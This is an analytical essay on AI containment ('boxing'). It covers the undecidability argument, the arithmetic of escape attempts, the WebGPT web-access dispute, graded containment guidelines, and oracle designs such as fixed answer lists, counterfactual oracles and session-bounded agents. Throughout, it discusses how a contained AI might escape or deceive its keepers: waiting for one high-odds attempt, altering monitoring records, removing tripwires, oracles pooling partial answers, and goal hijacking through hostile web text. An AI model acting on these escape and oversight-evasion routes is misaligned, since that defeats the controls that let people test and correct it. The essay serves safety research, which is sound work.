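The logic is sound and follows the standard method for proving a problem undecidable. To extend the result from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of the actions open to it harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

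The proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't show that each individual program is impossible to check. No general procedure solves the halting problem, yet anyone can see that a program that only prints one word will halt. Engineers who want to contain an AI need an answer only about their own system, and they may be able to build it in a form that is easier to check.

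An example that Alfonseca and colleagues use to show the difficulty of checking now illustrates this reply well. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes the most marks before stopping of any program its size. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 they reported that about 40 programs with five internal states had yet to be resolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining five-state case and proved that the long-standing champion was the winner, even though the general problem remains undecidable. The six-state case is still unsolved, which also shows how quickly the work gets harder.

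Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that engineers can verify programs from highly restricted classes and have used such methods in train scheduling. They don't think this can help with a superintelligence, because people who want help with epidemics or climate change will need a system written in a general programming language, with powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

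That is a reasonable prediction about what people will want to build, but it isn't part of the theorem. Even if a programming language can express unverifiable programs, some programs written in it can still be verified. The ability to simulate any program is also ordinary, since a web browser has it, within the limits of its memory.

The theorem also depends on requiring perfect control. Under the paper's definition, a control strategy must stop the system when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious checker that blocks every program it can't prove safe. Such a checker would never approve a harmful program, but it could block so many harmless ones that it would be of little use, since even a checker that blocks everything is safe. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that determines whether a program will stop within a million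 steps, because it can run the program for that many steps.

The assumption about harmful actions is also a problem because a box is supposed to remove those actions. A machine with no network connection can't use the network, whether or not anyone has predicted that it would try. By assuming that the system keeps at least one harmful action, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the box has failed to remove them all. They may well be right, because a useful box has an output and people act on it. But then the case against boxing rests on the system's influence over people, and the proof adds only that no checker can perfectly separate harmful outputs from harmless ones.

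They also concede that people run billions of programs every day with no proof of safety, and are confident for practical purposes that their phones won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical kind of safety extends to superintelligence. The theorem doesn't show whether they are right, because it concerns a guarantee of zero risk, not whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion.

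### Small risks and many attempts

People who accept that any one escape attempt has only a small chance of success often still expect a box to fail eventually, because its keepers have to stop every attempt.

If each escape attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a system that makes 1,000 attempts will probably escape. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one escape is about 63 per cent.

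Now suppose that the keepers notice half of all failed attempts, and that they shut the system down for good the first time they notice one. The first attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.1 per cent, as before. For a second attempt to take place, the first must fail and go unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.999 × 0.5, or 0.4995. A third requires this to happen twice, and so on. The total chance of escape is

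0.001 × (1 + 0.4995 + 0.4995² + …) = 0.001 ÷ 0.5005,

which is about 0.2 per cent. The box is no stronger than before, and the risk has fallen by a factor of more than 300.

| Share of failed attempts that keepers notice | Chance of escape if the first catch ends the series |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

The chance of escape falls mainly because a catch is assumed to end the series, which reduces the expected number of attempts from several hundred to about two. If the keepers notice half of the failed attempts but patch the hole and switch the system back on each time, and its chance per attempt stays the same, the total chance of escape returns to 63 per cent. Bostrom's impatient managers, who restart a machine after a token change, are in this position. Even if every laboratory stopped for good at its first catch, with 500 laboratories each running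 such a system, the chance of at least one escape would again be about 63 per cent.

The first calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. The 0.1 per cent might instead describe our uncertainty about whether there is one hidden flaw, which the system will certainly find if it exists. In that case, the total risk stays at 0.1 per cent even after a thousand attempts. Real attempts probably fall between these two cases, because the system and its keepers may both learn from failures.

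Time has a similar effect to repetition. *Interstellar communication* argues that even a strict military regime would eventually release its captive, because dictatorships are unstable and eventually get overthrown. If the institution guarding a box had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would probably collapse within a century, but the chance over five years would be only about 5 per cent. The argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent box than against one needed only until people find something better.

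Whether an escape would be a catastrophe depends on the premise that it is irreversible. If the keepers can find the escaped system and shut it down, the escape counts in these calculations as a failure that they caught. They might be unable to do that if the system could copy itself widely or persuade people to protect it. So irreversibility depends on capability too, and it is least plausible for the weak systems that would give keepers most of their experience.

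The assumption most generous to the keepers is a constant risk of 0.1 per cent. A system that attempts escape at random gives them warnings, but Bostrom's good planner behaves well until it expects to succeed. If it waits for an opportunity with a 90 per cent chance of success and tries only once, the risk is 90 per cent, no matter how good the keepers are at noticing failed attempts. Catching attempts then protects them only if the system misjudges its chances or such an opportunity never comes.

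## The view that restricting access costs more than it buys

Some researchers argue that boxing can be the worse choice even if the box usually holds. They point out that a laboratory can often get the same work from a less capable system with more access as from a more capable system with less. If capability is the main source of danger, using the less capable system is safer.

Alignment researchers argued about this in 2022 in their dispute over WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing version of GPT-3.

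### What WebGPT gained from the web

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model that used a text-only browser. At each step the model saw the question, part of the current page and a short record of its earlier actions, and it replied with one command. It could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, look for a phrase or save a quotation. In the main tests it could give at most 100 commands before writing an answer from the quotations it had saved.

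The access had a safety purpose. People had to judge the model's answers to train it, and checking an answer against a quoted source is much easier than researching the question from scratch.

Access to a browser also seems to have made up for a lot of capability. The researchers tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The smallest WebGPT gave true answers more often than the largest GPT-3 did without a browser, even though that GPT-3 had about 230 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets (175 billion compared with 760 million).

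This was not a clean comparison. WebGPT had also learned from human demonstrations, and its smallest version wrote four answers to each question and submitted the one that a scoring model ranked highest. People graded WebGPT's answers, but GPT-3's were graded automatically. Larger GPT-3 models were also no better at giving answers that were both true and informative, so size is a poor guide to ability on this test. The result suggests that access can replace some capability, but it doesn't show how much.

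How much a system with restricted access can replace must also depend on the task. A system needs access to report recent news but not to design proteins, so the case against restricting access is weakest for work that needs little access.

### Hilton's argument about cost

When it announced WebGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that browsing created new risks during training, because following a link can have side effects, such as confirming a subscription. OpenAI judged that the model was nowhere near capable enough to exploit such side effects dangerously, but it expected the risks to grow with capability and was working on safeguards. Nakano and colleagues held that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise as models improve, even during training.

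Jacob Hilton, who helped build WebGPT, addressed the worry that such work might let AI "out of the box". In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022), he called the worry worth taking seriously but the case for it weak. He argued that more capable systems need less access to cause harm, so only heavy restrictions would make much difference to safety, and those hinder research to a degree he found hard to justify. He preferred to assess the risks before each project and monitor the system while it ran. Giving weak models some access might even help, because researchers would find problems while the stakes were low.

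The argument is strongest for very weak and very strong systems. A very weak system is nearly harmless with or without a browser, and a very strong one might not need a browser to do harm. But there may be a period in between when a system could do serious damage with free access and could not escape from a sandbox. An ordinary restriction would be very useful then, and whether anyone imposed one might depend on habits formed earlier. Hilton raised this objection himself and didn't find it persuasive, but he asked to hear a better version.

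He also thought developers should consider carefully before training models on tasks that require side effects in the real world. WebGPT only had to read and answer. The trip-booking agents of 2025 do perform tasks with such effects, although a developer could train one on imitation websites.

### Habryka and Christiano

The longer dispute was in the comments on Hilton's August 2022 post about OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that WebGPT seemed to be one of OpenAI's most harmful projects. He agreed that GPT-3 was not capable enough to be dangerous when connected to the internet, but he objected to the direction of the research, which combined language models, a browser and reinforcement learning (a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score). He expected this to reward systems for acting independently where their actions could have permanent effects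 and would be hard to supervise.

Habryka also thought Hilton had drawn the wrong conclusion from his own premise. If a capable system can do great harm with very little access, that looks like a reason to restrict access severely. In Habryka's view, a laboratory that claims to lead on safety should accept the drawbacks of doing so.

Paul Christiano, who had written about cryptographic boxes in 2010 and later worked on alignment at OpenAI, replied that withholding web access creates a safety problem of its own, because a laboratory that still wants the same results has to build a more intelligent model. He believed that most of the risk of catastrophe came from models that pursue a goal in ways people don't understand, or that behave well only to deceive their makers, and that making models smarter was the main thing bringing such models closer. He therefore wanted less intelligent models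 doing more useful things, so his objection to this one limit on access was in effect an argument for limiting capability.

One of OpenAI's own observations supports him. OpenAI warned that a sufficiently capable model would choose sources that people found convincing, even if they gave an unfair picture of the evidence, and it reported early signs of this in WebGPT. The danger comes from the model's skill at predicting what its judges will find convincing, and a model without a browser could use that skill just as well to write a one-sided argument.

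Christiano also considered web access a minor risk compared with the other access a useful AI would need. A laboratory would want such a system to work on its internal software and help improve the next AI, and both jobs offer better opportunities for harm than a browser does. If the laboratory withheld that work as well, it would need an even more intelligent system to get anything useful done.

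Christiano also worried about what happens when a box fails. If a laboratory keeps a powerful, misaligned system safe only by sealing it off, one leak could be catastrophic. He thought that a custom of boxing would mainly raise the level of ability an AI had to reach before people considered it dangerous. A less capable system with ordinary access would probably show its faults earlier and do less damage. He accepted defence in depth, in which several imperfect safeguards back each other up, but he would not accept a more intelligent model in exchange for a small safeguard.

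Habryka accepted that discovering risky behaviour early was useful. He wanted such experiments to have strong safeguards and a clear warning that this kind of research should soon stop, and he thought WebGPT had provided neither. Other commenters doubted that early experiments would reveal the worst problems. For example, giving Bostrom's patient planner a browser early would not make it show its intentions.

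### Two systems of equal usefulness

Suppose a laboratory wants an assistant to answer questions about published research. It can use either a modest model with web access or a more capable model without it, and each answers 80 out of 100 questions well. Suppose also that serious harm happens only if the model has dangerous goals that its makers have missed and manages to act on them.

| | Modest model, web access | Capable model, sealed |
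|---|---|---|
| Chance of hidden dangerous goals | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of serious harm if it has them | 10% | 20% |
| Total risk | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The modest model is eight times safer, but the seal still helps. If the capable model's chance of causing harm would be 50 per cent with web access, its total risk without the seal would be 2 per cent, so the seal removes more than half of the risk, though not enough to make up for the extra capability.

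The figure to change is the 20 per cent. The sealed model becomes the safer choice if

4% × (chance of harm despite the seal) < 0.1%,

which means that the chance must be below 2.5 per cent. The seal would have to prevent more than 19 out of every 20 disasters that the same model would cause with web access. This is Hilton's point in numbers, since a moderate restriction on a capable system helps but a choice between the two systems may require a nearly perfect one.

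The result also depends on Christiano's belief that extra intelligence makes hidden dangerous goals more likely. If both models had a 1 per cent chance of having them, the seal would only need to bring the chance of harm below 10 per cent, which is far easier than bringing it below 2.5 per cent.

The example assumes that a laboratory that grants access settles for a less capable model. A laboratory could instead connect the capable model to the web, which would be the most useful option and, at 2 per cent, the most dangerous. Developers have mostly done this since 2022, giving newer, stronger models more access than older ones had. Christiano's argument doesn't support that choice, because it compares equally useful systems and these developers wanted more useful ones.

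### Replies to the trade-off

Habryka thought restricting access would help well before the restrictions became severe, because they also affect what a system learns. A model trained without contact with the outside world has a harder time forming an accurate picture of that world and doesn't learn how to manipulate the people in it. In the example, this reply concerns the modest model's 1 per cent chance of hidden dangerous goals. If training on the live web raised that chance above 8 per cent, the modest model's total risk would exceed the sealed model's 0.8 per cent.

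An eightfold increase seems unlikely for WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for some versions, though Habryka called the project roughly reinforcement learning on the internet. Their best model learned by imitating people, and a scoring model then chose the best of its 64 attempts at each answer. Christiano added that the reward came from people's judgements of answers and browsing, so the training did not reward long chains of consequences on the web that nobody could follow. The worry applies more to an agent that learns from the results of long tasks on live websites. Christiano thought the most sensible forms of boxing concerned the details of how developers set up training.

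The two returned to a similar trade-off in 2023. Christiano argued that, at a fixed level of capability, relying on agents assembled from language models was safer than relying on larger models, because such agents work through steps that people can read. Habryka expected developers to train whole agents by reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, which would make more of their planning unreadable. Developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily to train agents, which makes the approach Christiano favoured less attractive than it looked, though it doesn't show that a larger model with less access would be easier to understand.

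Web access can also weaken other safeguards. Habryka said that many alignment plans he had heard depended on denying an AI long-term memory, and that this becomes nearly impossible with direct internet access. The 10 per cent in the example may then be too low, because it reflects only a single extra opportunity, while a browser could undo several other restrictions. Christiano replied that, in the plans Habryka had in mind, an AI uprising is difficult mainly because other AI systems are present.

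Another reply in the thread questioned the choice between "smart and boxed" and "less smart and less boxed", because intelligence is not a single quantity. A system might be brilliant at its task but lack much of the knowledge it would need to take control of anything. The reply treated boxing largely as a way to control what a system knows, although a restriction that shapes what the system learns in training is a capability limit rather than boxing.

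If the sealed model's extra ability were all in chemistry, and it understood people and computers no better than the modest model, its chance of causing serious harm despite the seal might be 2 per cent. Its total risk would then be 0.08 per cent, slightly below the modest model's. Christiano's comparison is most convincing when extra intelligence improves everything at once, and much less so if developers can add ability in one field only. Experiments on removing knowledge from models could help show whether they can.

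The example also leaves out harm caused by outside attackers. *Navigating the Risks*, a 2024 survey of threats to AI agents, notes that WebGPT read outside web pages without sanitising them and had no defence against goal hijacking, in which hostile text replaces the user's aim with an attacker's. This can happen to a model that is not very intelligent and has no bad goals of its own. A hijacked WebGPT could do little more than give a bad answer, but a hijacked agent with a password and a budget could do more harm. For this kind of risk, lower capability does not clearly make up for wider access.

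### Precedents and the laboratories' plans

Much of Habryka's complaint was that WebGPT would draw more people into building systems that act through a browser, make AI more profitable and bring dangerous systems sooner. Another commenter pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with search access six months earlier, which weakens the claim that WebGPT set the precedent. But Facebook's system was more limited, because it wrote a search query and received documents, whereas WebGPT could follow links from page to page.

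Christiano said he would see the matter very differently if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1 per cent was a more reasonable starting estimate, because the project used about 4 or 5 per cent of the research staff. They differed partly because Christiano was counting only direct risk, which he thought came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and releasing them to the public. He agreed that including indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI to raise money, would move his estimate towards the project's share of OpenAI's work. He also accepted that the publicity might have made publishing WebGPT harmful on balance, though he didn't believe it had.

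Habryka said he would have agreed more with Christiano if the leading labs had a fuller solution to alignment. He thought the labs were counting on boxing, or something like it, to get useful research from systems they had not made trustworthy. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, disputed this. He had trouble naming anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic interested in extensive boxing, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind who thought about it.

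Habryka answered by quoting OpenAI's account of its alignment plans, which said that language models would not need unrestricted internet access to do alignment research. Shah read this as a plan to keep models off the internet during training so that they would turn out aligned, not as a plan to contain a hostile system afterwards. He suspected that Habryka thought the laboratories' training methods would obviously fail, and had wrongly assumed that the people using them agreed and were relying on boxing.

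In the same plan, OpenAI also said that alignment research needed only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields, and that these should be easier to align than systems much smarter than people. OpenAI was therefore proposing both a modest access limit and a capability limit. Habryka had called the whole plan "boxing", though he wasn't sure that was the right word.

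## The view that an imperfect box is still worth having

The people who worked hardest on building boxes mostly agreed that no box would last. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) cite Vinge's verdict and Yudkowsky's games, and accept that containment is not a long-term solution. They want it for use while developers work on something better, such as a system that learns what people value or one that helps its makers find and correct its faults (a property called corrigibility). An AI with both properties wouldn't need a box, but developers rarely get software right on the first try, and they have to run the faulty versions to find out what is wrong with them.

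A box for that purpose has to hold for the length of a test or a research project, against whatever system exists at the time.

### What a box does while it holds

A system that wants to be released has reason to interfere with any test of whether it should be. Babcock and colleagues argue that disconnecting the machine from the internet does nothing to protect the test, because a system that can alter its own monitoring records could make a failed test look like a pass. They therefore want barriers inside the laboratory as well, between the system and the instruments that measure it. Such barriers would also make Bostrom's tripwires more useful. An AI with full control of its hardware might remove a tripwire, but an internal barrier could keep the tripwire out of reach and hide its details from the AI.

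A box can also give researchers time, which is what Yampolskiy hoped his protocol would do. The value of that time depends on how they use it. Suppose they need three years to make a system trustworthy, and its box has a 20 per cent chance of failing each year. The box then has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of lasting long enough. The chance that it still holds after ten years is only 11 per cent, and if nobody has worked on the problem by then, the system inside is as dangerous as it was at the start.

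Many accidents don't involve a superhuman or hostile system. A coding agent freeing disk space might delete the only record of a laboratory's experiments. If the agent is working on a copy inside a sandbox, the laboratory loses only the copy. The sandbox protects the original even if nobody foresaw the mistake or understands why the agent made it, and the arguments about superhuman persuasion don't apply.

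Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its designers intended, and safe if it doesn't cause a catastrophe. By these definitions, a hostile system is safe if its box holds, and an aligned system can be unsafe if it miscalculates how much cooling a reactor needs. Boxing doesn't improve a system's goals, but this is an objection only if somebody offers the box as a solution to alignment. It does matter to anyone who plans to rely on boxing alone, because the laboratory still has a system it can't release, and another laboratory may run a similar one without a box.

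### A box that researchers will use

Babcock and colleagues worry that their guidelines could lead to a container that is secure but unusable. They think it would be worse still if the container were usable up to a point and a researcher then broke something essential to get round a limitation. They expect mundane causes, namely that the container doesn't work with the researchers' usual tools or is too annoying to set up.

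They propose light, medium and heavy grades of containment, so that a laboratory can match the burden of containment to the risk. Heavy containment would limit communication so strictly that an AI could not send a message complex enough to manipulate anyone. For everyday work, they want a prototype assembled from existing security tools, with support for the graphics processors and distributed computing that machine learning relies on. They also want its builders to give early versions to AI researchers and ask what gets in the way of their work.

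A weaker container can reduce total risk more than a strict one if more laboratories use it. Suppose a strict container removes 90 per cent of the risk at any laboratory that uses it, but only one laboratory in five does. If all the laboratories are equally risky, total risk falls by 18 per cent. A light container that removes half of the risk, and that four in five laboratories use, reduces the total by 40 per cent. But if nearly all of the danger comes from the one laboratory with the most capable system, the result depends almost entirely on which container that laboratory uses. A light container also hinders research much less, because it leaves researchers most of what they need.

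Babcock and colleagues looked at the major products for isolating software and found that critical flaws had been discovered in every one within the previous two years. They see no reason to think any of these products could withstand an intelligence greater than ours. They recommend starting early, because a security system can be trusted only after years of independent review, and combining several different kinds of container so that a flaw in one doesn't open the others.

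### Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes a similar case for defence in depth around oracles, whose keepers can add many further layers of precaution.

Suppose that a box and a monitoring system each fail 10 per cent of the time, and that harm requires both to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for either safeguard alone.

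Suppose instead that both safeguards depend on the same administrator and fail only when he makes a mistake. Each still fails 10 per cent of the time, but they fail at the same times, so the chance of harm is 10 per cent and the second safeguard adds no protection.

Most real cases fall in between. Let *c* be the chance of an event that disables both safeguards, and let each also fail separately, with probability *q*, when that event doesn't occur. For each safeguard to fail 10 per cent of the time overall, *q* must satisfy

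*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q* = 0.1,

and the chance that both fail is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*².

| Chance of a shared cause | Chance that both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% |

A shared cause that occurs only once in a hundred cases nearly doubles the risk. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal it, because each would still fail 10 per cent of the time in every row.

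A system clever enough to escape the box is probably clever enough to defeat the monitor as well, so the two safeguards won't fail independently, even if different companies built them. Defence in depth therefore protects most against accidents and moderately capable systems, and least against the superintelligence that dominated the early debate.

Even then, a poor box can reduce the risk. If an attempt to align a superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the box would fail to hold the resulting system 90 per cent of the time, the box lowers the overall risk from 10 per cent to 9. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on what developers would have to give up to build and use the box.

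### A fixed list of answers

A more secure box doesn't make the system's messages to its keepers any safer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the box itself is perfectly secure and makes the remaining problem as hard as possible. It supposes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that its main goal is to escape, and that it could write at least one message that would get it released.

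One of their designs lets the oracle choose only from a list of answers that people have drawn up and judged safe. In the strictest version, the only answers are "yes" and "no". In another, the list is the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Its reward depends on the company's rank. With 11 companies on the list, the best choice would earn 1, the second best 0.9 and the worst 0. Limiting the output makes checking much easier, because the keeper has to judge only the answers on the list and not every possible program, which Alfonseca and colleagues proved no procedure can do correctly.

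The list also limits how much information comes out. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and a choice among 1,000 answers carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A thousand such choices carry about 10,000 bits, which is a little over three pages of English at roughly 3,000 bits per page.

This limits how complicated the oracle's messages can be. If a piece of software takes a million bits to describe, the oracle can't transmit it in 1,000 answers, however intelligent it is. A protein of 100 amino acids takes about 432 bits to specify, because each position has 20 possibilities. The protein laboratory therefore could not receive even one new sequence through a single choice from the list, but it could ask the oracle which of 1,000 sequences its chemists already understand would work best.

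The ceiling doesn't limit the damage that an answer can do. Answering "Is it safe to restart the reactor?" takes only one bit, and a wrong answer could be disastrous. The calculation also doesn't cover information that leaks out in other ways, which was Lampson's problem in 1973.

Answers that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust messages of up to 5 bits, enough for 32 different answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. These people could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second, but they have checked only the 32 possible halves, not the 1,024 ways to pair them. If nobody can verify the first half before the second arrives, each oracle could supply part of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the release that followed. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore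 want people to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. They also require an oracle that cares only about its next reward, since one that planned across many questions could assemble the message alone.

Some questions are unsuitable even for a single answer. If investors buy whatever share the oracle names as the best performer, it can choose the result instead of predicting it, because naming an unlikely share can push that share to the top.

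The main objection to the list is that whoever writes it has to know what is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones, but they don't explain how to estimate it, and the reactor question suggests that for some decisions a single bit can be harmful. The list also limits the oracle to possibilities that people have already thought of, though that is enough for many questions. A laboratory deciding which of 50 research projects to fund needs only a number from 1 to 50, and it could judge the oracle by funding the oracle's choice alongside another project picked at random.

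### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The same paper's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. The design is meant to remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers.

1. People ask a question whose answer they will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit in three months' time.
2. The oracle writes its answer.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic scorer waits for the real result, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event.
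4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can therefore get a reward only when nobody sees its answer. It gains nothing by persuading a reader to release it, because once someone reads the answer its reward is zero whatever the reader does. It can't predict which answers the system will hide, so its best policy is always to give the answer that would be accurate if nobody read it.

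The scoring formula has to reward honest estimates, as minus the square of the error does. If a profit is equally likely to be 100 or 200, an oracle that answers 100 has an average squared error of 5,000. If it answers 150, the true average, the error is always 50 and its square is 2,500, which is the lowest average any answer can achieve.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Once a prediction was published, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. If a company would earn 6 with no prediction published, the counterfactual oracle should predict 6, and once people read this the company earns 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would do better to predict 10.5, which is perfectly accurate only because publishing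 it raises the profit to 4.2 + 6.3, or 10.5.

In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, as it should under this design. The result also shows the design's drawback, which is that the oracle describes what would happen without its answer, and readers have to work out for themselves what difference the answer will make.

This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. A counterfactual oracle can forecast an epidemic that its readers then prevent, without being penalised for the false forecast. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

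*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) supports the central claim with a diagram of what affects what. In the diagram, the state of the actual world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change the world. That conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate. The state of the world would affect the reward if the oracle could influence the automatic scorer, or if people whose answer was erased put the same question to a second oracle and read its answer.

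The heaviest restriction is that people can ask only questions whose results the scorer can measure without using the answer. The oracle can usefully answer whether a new drug works only if somebody tests the drug whenever the system hides the answer. For the protein laboratory, machines would have to make and test a molecule that no chemist had looked at, which is the step the laboratory most wanted to control. Learning is also slow, because the oracle gets feedback only from hidden answers. Getting 1,000 rounds of feedback takes about 100,000 questions if the system hides one answer in 100.

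### An agent whose reward stops at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that can take on any task its operator sets. The operator sits with the computer in a sealed room. At each step, the agent writes text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to leave, the computer ends the session before the door opens and gives a reward of zero for every remaining step. The agent is built to maximise its reward for the current session only.

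The agent could perhaps persuade the operator to do something outside the room that would give it power over the world. But the operator can't act on this until he leaves, and by then the agent has already received all the reward it cares about. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent has no use for power outside the room, however intelligent it becomes.

The agent also has to believe this, and it learns about the world from experience. It might come to think that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, and that a person outside could change that number later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience just as well as the true one.

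Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent prefer theories that need little memory to predict what happens during a session. They give a theory that needs ℓ units of memory a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a theory that needs 10 more units than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Tracking both the room and the outside world should take more memory than tracking the room alone, so the agent should end up favouring theories in which outside events don't affect the current reward.

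Given that assumption and some others, they prove that the agent will probably settle permanently on harmless theories, and that the probability of this approaches one as β approaches zero. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses for it. They offer a little evidence for the assumption about memory. Among programs that did better than the median on a public leaderboard for learning agents, those that handled larger environments used more memory.

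The main objection is that both results hold only in the limit. The proof doesn't establish when the agent becomes harmless, and for the period before then Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible, but if it's wrong, the room is the only protection against an ambitious agent. The agent also can't be built as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later treatment of the same agent, still makes only informal claims about the early period and describes the design as impractical.

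Even an agent that is harmless in this sense is rewarded for convincing the operator, and a convincing answer is not always right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer and try again, for instance by asking the agent in the next session for the best argument against a new proposal. This is less reassuring when the answer is a protein, since people might discover the fault only when the protein causes harm.

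A practical version, like the counterfactual oracle, would also need a system whose goal is exactly the reward its makers defined. Developers who train a neural network with rewards can't be sure of that, because the network may acquire some other goal that happened to earn reward during training. If that goal extends past the end of the session, closing the door no longer protects anyone. In Bostrom's terms, both designs rely on motivation selection as well as boxing. An oracle that only makes a single choice from a fixed list relies on motivation selection much less, because its goal doesn't matter if every answer on the list is safe.

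### Testing in simulated worlds

If nobody can be sure of a system's goals, a laboratory might try to learn them by watching it somewhere harmless. In 2022, Jacob Cannell developed his earlier proposal for keeping AIs in simulated worlds into a way of testing them. Developers would raise AI agents in a world whose inhabitants know nothing about computers, such as an imitation of a medieval society, and observe how they treat one another. They would then keep the designs that reliably produced agents that cared about others.

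The proposal addresses the worry that an agent good at planning will behave well only until its developers let it out. An agent that doesn't know there is an outside world has no reason to fake good behaviour for it. The box also needs very little output, because the developers want to learn about the design and don't need an agent to give them advice or design a molecule.

However, the method depends on the agents' ignorance, which a laboratory can preserve only by controlling all the data they learn from. Today's language models are no longer ignorant in this way, so developers would have to train a different kind of system from the beginning. It is also uncertain how far the results would carry over, because an agent's sharing food in a simulated village does not show what it would do with a thousand times the power of everyone around it.

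### False confidence

A partial box could make matters worse if it leads people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. A laboratory might run a more capable system because the box is there, or postpone alignment work because the danger seems under control. Christiano feared a version of this, that boxing would raise the level of ability people regard as dangerous.

The weaker the box, the more easily overconfidence can cancel its benefit, and light containment has the best chance of wide adoption. A box that halves the risk from a system does no good if the laboratory responds by running systems that are twice as risky, and does harm if they are three times as risky. A box that removes 90 per cent of the risk is still useful unless the laboratory responds by running systems at least ten times as risky.

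Passing a test inside the box can have the same effect, if the keepers forget that Bostrom's patient planner would pass it too.

This argument concerns how people respond to a box, so its strength varies between laboratories. It has little force when a laboratory would have run the same system anyway, as is usual for a company that already sells coding agents and is deciding whether to sandbox them, but much more when the box is the reason for running the system. A laboratory can guard against this effect by deciding which systems it is willing to run before it considers the box, and then using the box anyway.

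## The view that limiting capability deserves its own research

Boxing is meant for a system that could do great harm if it escaped. Some researchers would rather build a system that doesn't need to be contained, because it lacks either the ability or the drive to cause a catastrophe. An AI built only to design proteins is the simplest case, since its makers could leave it connected to the internet for years. Yudkowsky's AI-box games and Vinge's prisoner analogy give no reason to worry about it, because it makes no plans and can't talk to anybody.

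On this view, arguments about escape don't settle whether capability limits are worth having, so the limits need their own research. They can fail because developers may be wrong about what they left out, other people may put it back, and a program that makes no plans can still design a harmful molecule. Four proposals made between 2012 and 2025 limit quite different things, and some are much more vulnerable than others to the old objections to boxing.

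### A tool that displays its plan

Holden Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking it to assess the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he declined to recommend it. The institute hoped to work out what goals a superintelligence should have before anyone built one. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching the machine on would end badly, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the result. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

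Karnofsky preferred what he calls a tool, a machine that works like Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Tools and agents both use the data they have to calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could equally well have worked as a tool, listing its top answers with a score beside each.

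Karnofsky distinguished a tool from the oracle of the boxing debate. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was an agent that had its own goals and that people hoped to control by force. A tool has no goals, so he saw nothing to trap and no reason to expect deliberate trickery. He complained that the Singularity Institute had published practically nothing on the idea.

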